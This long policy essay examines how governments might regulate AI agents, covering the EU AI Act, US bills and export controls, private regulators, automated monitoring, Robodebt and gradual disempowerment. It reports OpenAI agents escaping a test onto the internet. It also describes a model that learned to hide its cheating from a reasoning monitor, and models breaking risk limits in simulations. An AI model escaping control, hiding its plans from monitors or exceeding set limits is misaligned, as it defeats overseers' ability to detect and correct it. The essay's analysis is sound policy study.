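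A government backstop also brings back moral hazard, at public expense. The federal programme that shares terrorism losses charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful. But a government would probably compensate victims of a large AI disaster even if it hadn't promised to. If it agreed terms beforehand, it could at least charge developers a premium and inspect their safeguards.

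## Regulators writing rules while agents change

A government that inspects developers' safeguards needs rules to judge them by, and agents may change before officials finish writing those rules. The European Union started earliest, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026, before its most demanding duties took effect.

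### How the AI Act applies to agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of them count as "AI systems", which the Act defines broadly enough to include software with varying levels of autonomy. But most duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, state its accuracy and design it so that a person can monitor and stop it.

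An agent that can do almost any office job is hard to classify by its intended use. One that reviews leases may be outside the high-risk category until somebody uses it in a lawsuit, where it might come close to evaluating evidence for a court. Experts who tried to classify 106 uses of AI were unable to place nearly 40 per cent of them. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service, not just in a disclaimer.

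Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers of those models must assess and reduce dangers including hacking and loss of control. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It fits agents better than the rest of the regime does because it calls for testing models with tools attached and over long sequences of actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

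Gardhouse and colleagues find several gaps in the Act. Suppliers must specify how a person should oversee a high-risk agent, but the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out those measures. Companies that make the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories. Under the Act, a "stop" button should also bring a system to a safe state, but there may be no safe state for an agent that has already sent half of a company's payments to the wrong accounts.

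### Reporting serious incidents

Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

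| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

These deadlines do little to make a developer notice an incident. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. HSF Kramer adds that whether such an event meets the Act's definition depends on its consequences, which investigators may take weeks to establish.

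It can also be hard to show that the model caused the harm. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's records after misreading the output of a database tool. The model, the tool and the hospital's permissions may all have contributed, and a different organisation may hold the logs for each. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office start by pooling the information companies already have to report.

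### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced its role in the breach. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept that date but postponed the high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and systems built into products have until August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties applied, but these were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took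 effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to amend a law that had taken more than three years to pass. The EU can evidently revise rules quickly, but this revision largely delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists one change that should help with agents, a wider enforcement role for the AI Office. The office now generally supervises a system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model still answers to a national authority, while the AI Office supervises the model.

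The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, and only two of its six units deal with the rules that matter for agents. METR, a private organisation that mostly evaluates the risks of agents, had about 30 employees. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Office to have 200 people implementing the Act, half of them in its safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to slow recruitment and partly to pay.

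| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

No public agency can match the companies' pay. But the lowest salary for these roles at the British institute, also a public body, is higher than the highest at the AI Office.

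### The American path

The United States had no comparable statute when its government changed its approach to AI safety in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed such risks and tried to override state safety laws.

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the order sought to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, but could not fund it without Congress.

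On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further. It used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

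The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

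### Bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to regulating agents directly. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would need to be able to shut those systems down, and would have to report incidents such as a system resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody intended. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

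Disobeying an order would cost a developer up to $20 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If one model brought in a fifth of that, about $27 million, paying the fine could be cheaper than switching the model off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would probably worry the developer more.

The bill might not cover the kind of breach that made it topical. Its sponsors had a draft by 13 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when they reached the public internet, but the sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

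*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. That matters because OpenAI was running its agents internally when they escaped. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which could avoid the problem of proving intent. It would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

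| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it | Does it address agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary | Only through the models they run on |
| Export controls | Yes | Commerce Department | Only by restricting particular models |
| White House Accord | No | A White House task force sets deadlines | Only through companies' general controls |
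| AI Kill Switch Act | It would | Homeland Security | Yes, including loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce, using independent verifiers | Mainly through models |
| MONITOR Act | It would require approval before release | Commerce, using independent verifiers | Mainly through models |
| SAFE AI Act | It would | Commerce, using its own evaluators | Yes, through liability and required human oversight |

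None of the four bills is law. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

California already has a binding law on frontier developers, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how the state implements it to matter well beyond California. The law's main duties depend on the developer's size, not on a system's intended use. This avoids Europe's classification problem, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

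### Rulemaking time and capability growth

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that an agent can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task would take a human. Trout and colleagues, who studied insurance for agents, estimate that this length doubles about every four months. The table assumes this rate continues.

| Step in rulemaking | Time | Growth in task length |
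|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | 8 months | 4 times |
| Yearly update of definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act | 12 months | 8 times |
| EU postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 16 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 18 months | 23 times |
| AI Act's entry into force to its first high-risk duties | 40 months | About 1,000 times |

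Pretraining loss also suggests rapid change. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before its developer trains it for particular tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

A law that takes effect in 18 months also depends on a forecast of AI progress, and most recent forecasts have been too low. Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but a legislature that relied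 on their forecasts would be depending on the firms it meant to regulate.

These comparisons can show that a rule tied to a fixed level of technology will go out of date. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today, the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, would cost $12.5 million in three years. The Act would no longer cover it, although it would be just as capable. The bill therefore directs officials to update its definitions every year. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. Officials would then depend less on companies for such measurements.

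The comparisons don't show that harm grows as fast as task length. An agent that can work alone for a month is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous as one that can work alone for a day. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, and pretraining loss has no fixed relationship to anything regulators care about. Nor do the comparisons show that every rule goes out of date. A number plate identifies a car's owner at any speed, and a rule that somebody must answer for each agent could likewise still work as agents become more capable.

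### Standards, rules and emergency powers

Some of the oldest law, such as the duty to take reasonable care, doesn't need rewriting as agents change. A court can apply the same standard to a developer in 2026 and to the developer of a far more capable system in 2030. But a developer may not learn what reasonable care required until a judge decides, possibly years after the harm. The Code of Practice has a similar weakness, since it often lets developers choose measures they consider "appropriate" and justify them.

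The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared detailed rules with broad standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more to apply, because people have to work out its meaning case by case. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if more than 100 cases arise before it goes out of date. With 40 cases a year, a rule that lasts ten years is worth writing, but one that lasts two years is not. If agents raised the number of cases to 400 a year, even the two-year rule would cost $18 million, compared with $81 million for the standard. Fast change is therefore a reason to prefer standards, but agents may cause enough disputes to make even short-lived rules worth writing.

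Regulators can also act quickly without new legislation. California barred Waymo from its freeways five days after the latest incident, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models without a new statute. This is good evidence that governments can keep up.

Fast government action is harder to check, however. American export-control law exempts most decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, and Anthropic's models were back within 19 days, before a court would normally have finished hearing a challenge. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell which tests its model must pass, and outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. The AI Kill Switch Act is better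 in this respect because it names the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress and provides for an appeal.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments could instead use private regulators to write rules faster. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that a government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them and require each developer to buy oversight from one. These regulators would write and revise the detailed rules, compete to find cheaper methods and lose their licences if they failed to achieve the outcomes. They could also pay market salaries, which the AI Office can't.

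The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills use private bodies more narrowly, to verify what developers do. In a reaction to the FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes will work, whereas even perfect rules won't if they can't change.

Private regulators competing for customers may also have reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If three private regulators divided five equally valuable customers, each would have one or two, and losing one would cost it at least half its income. American aviation officials delegated much of the approval work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories,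 government testing could be faster and more independent, but the government would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release.

A draft bill from Anthropic would let laboratories pay their own registered evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Payment can also influence evaluators even if it does not depend on the results, because the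 laboratory decides whether to hire them again.

The government would still have to measure whether the private regulators were achieving the outcomes it had set. Robotaxis can be compared with the crash rate of human drivers, but there is no similar baseline for agents that manage email or accounts.

### Supervision by AI

Software may be the only way to monitor agents continuously. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend lasting visibility into what agents do after release, instead of occasional reports, and point to research on automated monitoring. Even an accurate monitor could overwhelm officials with false alarms. If it checked 30 million actions a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 30,000 false alarms, or 240 for each of the AI Office's 125 employees. Officials would need a second system to sort the alarms, and if both systems ran on the same model as the agents,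 all three might share the same blind spots.

One study they cite, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. In one comparison, the monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its plans out of the reasoning and often cheated anyway. Fining developers for what their models write could have the same effect, because the easiest way to avoid the fine would be to train the models to write something else.

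## When governments hand their own work to machines

A regulator that monitors AI agents with software still employs officials to deal with the alarms. Governments have also used software to make decisions about citizens with few officials involved. Australia did this between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments. The program was far simpler than an AI agent, but citizens would normally turn to the government that ran it for protection.

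### Robodebt

Australia bases most working-age benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency took a person's income from annual tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first six months of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. They then lose the job, claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads the pay over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The real rules were more complicated, but suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person then seems entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, and the agency demands A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights,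 or A$5,850, when they owe nothing. Averaging also understates what they earned while working, but that doesn't cancel the error, because they claimed no benefits in those months.

Deanna Amato's case was similar. She had worked full-time for half a year before becoming a student, and her 2019 court challenge led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, showed on the website Austaxpolicy that such cases must have been common. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income all year, and even among those on parenting payments, only 5 to 10 per cent did.

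The agency asked people to explain the difference between the two figures and treated those who didn't as debtors. It took repayments from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In the resulting class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge (Beach, 2026) put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people had more than one debt, and in 2020 the government began refunding about 470,000 debts.

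| Institution | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government lawyers | Warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law |
| Cabinet | Approved the scheme in 2015 on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal risk |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Rejected averaging in many individual cases, without stopping the scheme |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigated in 2017, but an official deliberately misled it |
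| Federal Court | Took Amato's case in 2019 and approved compensation in 2021 and 2026 |
| Royal Commission | Brought thousands of internal documents to light and reported in 2023 |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission | Found in 2026 that two of six officials had acted corruptly |

The harm was easy to detect and trace. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Everyone knew who was running it, and the law already set a standard. But the government ignored the tribunal and its own lawyers for almost three more years. Outsiders did most of the correcting, including a student with a legal aid lawyer and the royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither of the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence, according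 to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A loss of that size would strongly deter a company, but taxpayers bore this one, not the ministers and officials who had kept the scheme going.

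The victims' first settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million. They reopened the case after the Royal Commission, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, so the average payment can be no more than about A$3,500 after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. Services Australia expects payments based on individual assessments to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

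The second settlement was much larger partly because the documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. Such a claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Lawyers could look for that proof in legal advice, briefings and drafts that people had written to one another. If an AI agent told to recover overpayments had devised averaging itself, perhaps no official would have known enough to commit the wrong. The Hugging Face breach raises a similar difficulty, but a government, unlike OpenAI, also controls the courts' budget and writes the statutes.

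The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, which the government accepted at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission proposed publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Publication would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because its mistake, averaging annual income over 26 fortnights, is easy to find. It would help less with a language model, because a reader can't tell from the model's parameters how it will decide a particular claim.

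### AI in public agencies since 2025

Governments use AI to detect fraud, process records and allocate resources, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes. The examples below range from systems already in use to little more than a stated ambition, and only some involve agents.

| Public body | Task | Human review | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | Label contracts for cancellation | Staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, according to the department | Used in 2025, with serious errors |
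| US Medicare | Screen requests for certain treatments in six states | A clinician must make any refusal | Began in January 2026 |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Help staff with work in several steps, such as reviewing applications | Staff choose whether to use the agents | Offered to staff in December 2025 |
| US Defense Department | Check proposed actions against the national defence strategy | Employees would consult the agents | A senior official's aim |
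| Albania | Oversee public contracts through an AI "minister" called Diella | Not clear from the announcement | Announced in September 2025 |

The clearest example of the results is a program that reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, wrote it to have a language model read contracts and label those the department could drop. ProPublica found that the program read only the opening pages of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Because the program only sorted documents, a person could still catch the error before anybody lost a contract. DOGE also tried AI agents on open-ended tasks. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing about AI and bureaucracy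 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, judged that it did so "often very badly".

In the Medicare programme, private companies do the screening and earn a share of the money that refusals save. This makes the clinician's review important, but it protects patients only if the clinician has time to do it. Suppose an agency uses an agent to decide 1 million claims a year, and a proper check takes five minutes. About 56 reviewers, each working 1,500 hours a year, could check every claim. Ten reviewers would have only 54 seconds per claim. They would probably approve most of the agent's decisions and then take the blame for the mistakes, much like the safety driver in Tempe.

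An agency could check fewer claims if it had good evidence that the agent was reliable. But Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that existing tests of agents don't meet the needs of public bodies. One difficulty is that a test can award a point for the right answer, while a person who loses a benefit is also owed reasons and a chance to appeal.

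### If governments needed people less

Australia could do without the officials who used to investigate each discrepancy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask what would happen if governments and companies could do without most people. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power.

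The argument starts from the claim that states and markets serve people fairly well because people steer them. People do this deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

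The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, traced the growth of more responsive states partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. But needing people can also lead the powerful to coerce them. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, recall that the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe. Workers in the west gained power and feudalism weakened, while lords in the east held down wages and serfdom grew stronger. Labour had become more valuable in both places, so its value alone can't have decided who benefited.

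The next premise is that institutions will serve people less well once those institutions need people less. Suppose a government could save $10 billion a year by cutting public health care, but the resulting illness would reduce workers' earnings, and the tax on them, by 2 per cent. If that tax raises $800 billion a year, the government would lose $16 billion, more than it saves, so it has a reason to keep funding health care even if it doesn't care about the patients. If AI takes over most jobs and the tax raises only $200 billion, the government would lose $4 billion in tax and end up $6 billion better off by making the cut.

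Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world example is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them. The evidence for this is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that it was not. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote.

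Votes may be a weaker protection if a government no longer needs people to enforce its orders. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Autonomous weapons would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to, which is one reason to want agents that obey the law. AI surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew. There is good evidence that human security forces limit rulers, but nobody has yet seen a state that could manage without them.

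Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. The evidence is suggestive at best. Some models broke risk limits to seek higher returns in simulated investment jobs, but the ministers and officials behind Robodebt pursued a savings target for years with ordinary software.

They also expect a failure in one institution to spread to others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes. Attempts at repair could make matters worse. If AI left most people without wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The tobacco example is solid evidence that economic power can become political power, but it doesn't show that the process would continue until people had no influence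 left.

That final step, which the paper says could end in human extinction, is a forecast with no precedent. Oppressive governments have so far needed people to run them, and many collapsed when those people stopped cooperating. A government run by machines might not have that weakness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

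### Expertise and dissent

Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think AI has already begun to damage institutions. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that people who hand their thinking to AI don't build up expertise to pass on, that AI skips the stages at which somebody might reflect or object, and that it isolates people who would otherwise learn to work within shared rules. They think this mostly happens when AI works as its makers intended, so preventing misuse would not be enough (Stanford CIS, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*).

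Robodebt partly supports the charge about dissent. Lawyers and tribunal members objected, and their objections later helped the victims prove their case. If the agency had automated the legal advice and the appeals as well as the debts, it might have left no record of objections. But managers overrode the objections for years, so having people who could object was not enough.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. He argues that a tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between an imperfect chatbot and no help. Perlman disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had helped to draft the reply. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds the reply somewhat beside the point, because Perlman weighs what institutions produce and says little about the habits that hold them together.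 Horwitz also notes that trust in institutions had been falling for years before AI arrived, and likens AI to an accelerant on a house already burning. If he is right, it will be hard to measure how much of the decline AI causes.

### One more social technology

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace a bureaucracy at all. They regard large language models as a new "social technology" that, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy, makes a complicated society manageable by simplifying it. A price sums up many facts about supply and demand, a census form puts people into categories, and a language model compresses an enormous body of text. Every simplification leaves something out, which usually hurts some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades. This made trade much easier but let the owners of grain elevators mix good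 wheat with poor and sell the blend at the higher grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

Some people close to the Trump administration expected AI to make government simply carry out orders. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan, predicted in 2025 that managers would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would ask how high. Farrell and Shalizi answer that officials do much more than obey. During the Depression, for instance, an American jobs agency had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No formula determines how much of one goal to give up for the other, so the choice is political, and officials at every level make smaller choices of the same kind.

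They also argue that statistical models do worse in rare situations because their makers train them to do well on average. An official who meets an odd case can rethink what the policy is for, whereas an algorithm may wrongly apply the usual rule with high confidence. This argument has held up less well than the one about politics. A model that can disprove a conjecture in geometry can evidently do more than repeat common patterns. However, mathematicians can check a proof, and there is no similar way to check whether an agency has struck the right balance between preventing fraud and paying people on time.

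Farrell and Shalizi's "own hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will prove harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. Junior officials already distort the statistics that their superiors use to judge them, and could learn to distort the documents an AI system reads. This is a good argument against expecting a perfectly obedient state, but a weaker one against Kulveit and colleagues, because people can lose influence even if the machines govern badly. Robodebt, for example, collected A$751 million even though it calculated debts badly.

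### Keeping control by law

People could also stop the process. Legislatures can require a human decision before the state takes away someone's benefits or liberty, and shareholders can dismiss directors who hand too much of a company to agents. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for including the feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out strikes, protests, elections and other feedback that would slow it. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail. They expect companies and countries that keep people in charge to lose ground to competitors that don't.

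Competition doesn't always remove expensive protections, though. The United States still uses jury trials, which are slow and costly, and rich countries stayed rich after banning most child labour. But voters secured those protections while employers and armies still needed people, so the examples can't show how much power a vote would have on its own. Shareholders' control is less widely spread than voters', since the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of household-owned shares. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict, and doesn't promise a peaceful correction.

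### More capacity for weak agencies

AI could strengthen public institutions, especially understaffed ones. It might help courts with their backlogs, or let the EU's AI Office read far more of what developers send it. Farrell and Shalizi accept that language models can combine information scattered across a large organisation, such as paper files in a Nebraska field office and statistics in Florida. Nagar and Eaves recommend that governments build their own expertise, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute and France with a public-sector laboratory. If an agency buys an AI agent and dismisses the staff who understood the work, it may be unable to tell when the agent is wrong or to take the work back.

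Robodebt is a useful test of how much extra capacity can achieve. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency set up a system to alert senior officials to tribunal decisions that raised important legal questions. A language model could do much of that sorting cheaply, and in 2016 one might have shown within days that tribunal members kept rejecting income averaging. But the department's lawyers had already raised the same problem in 2014.
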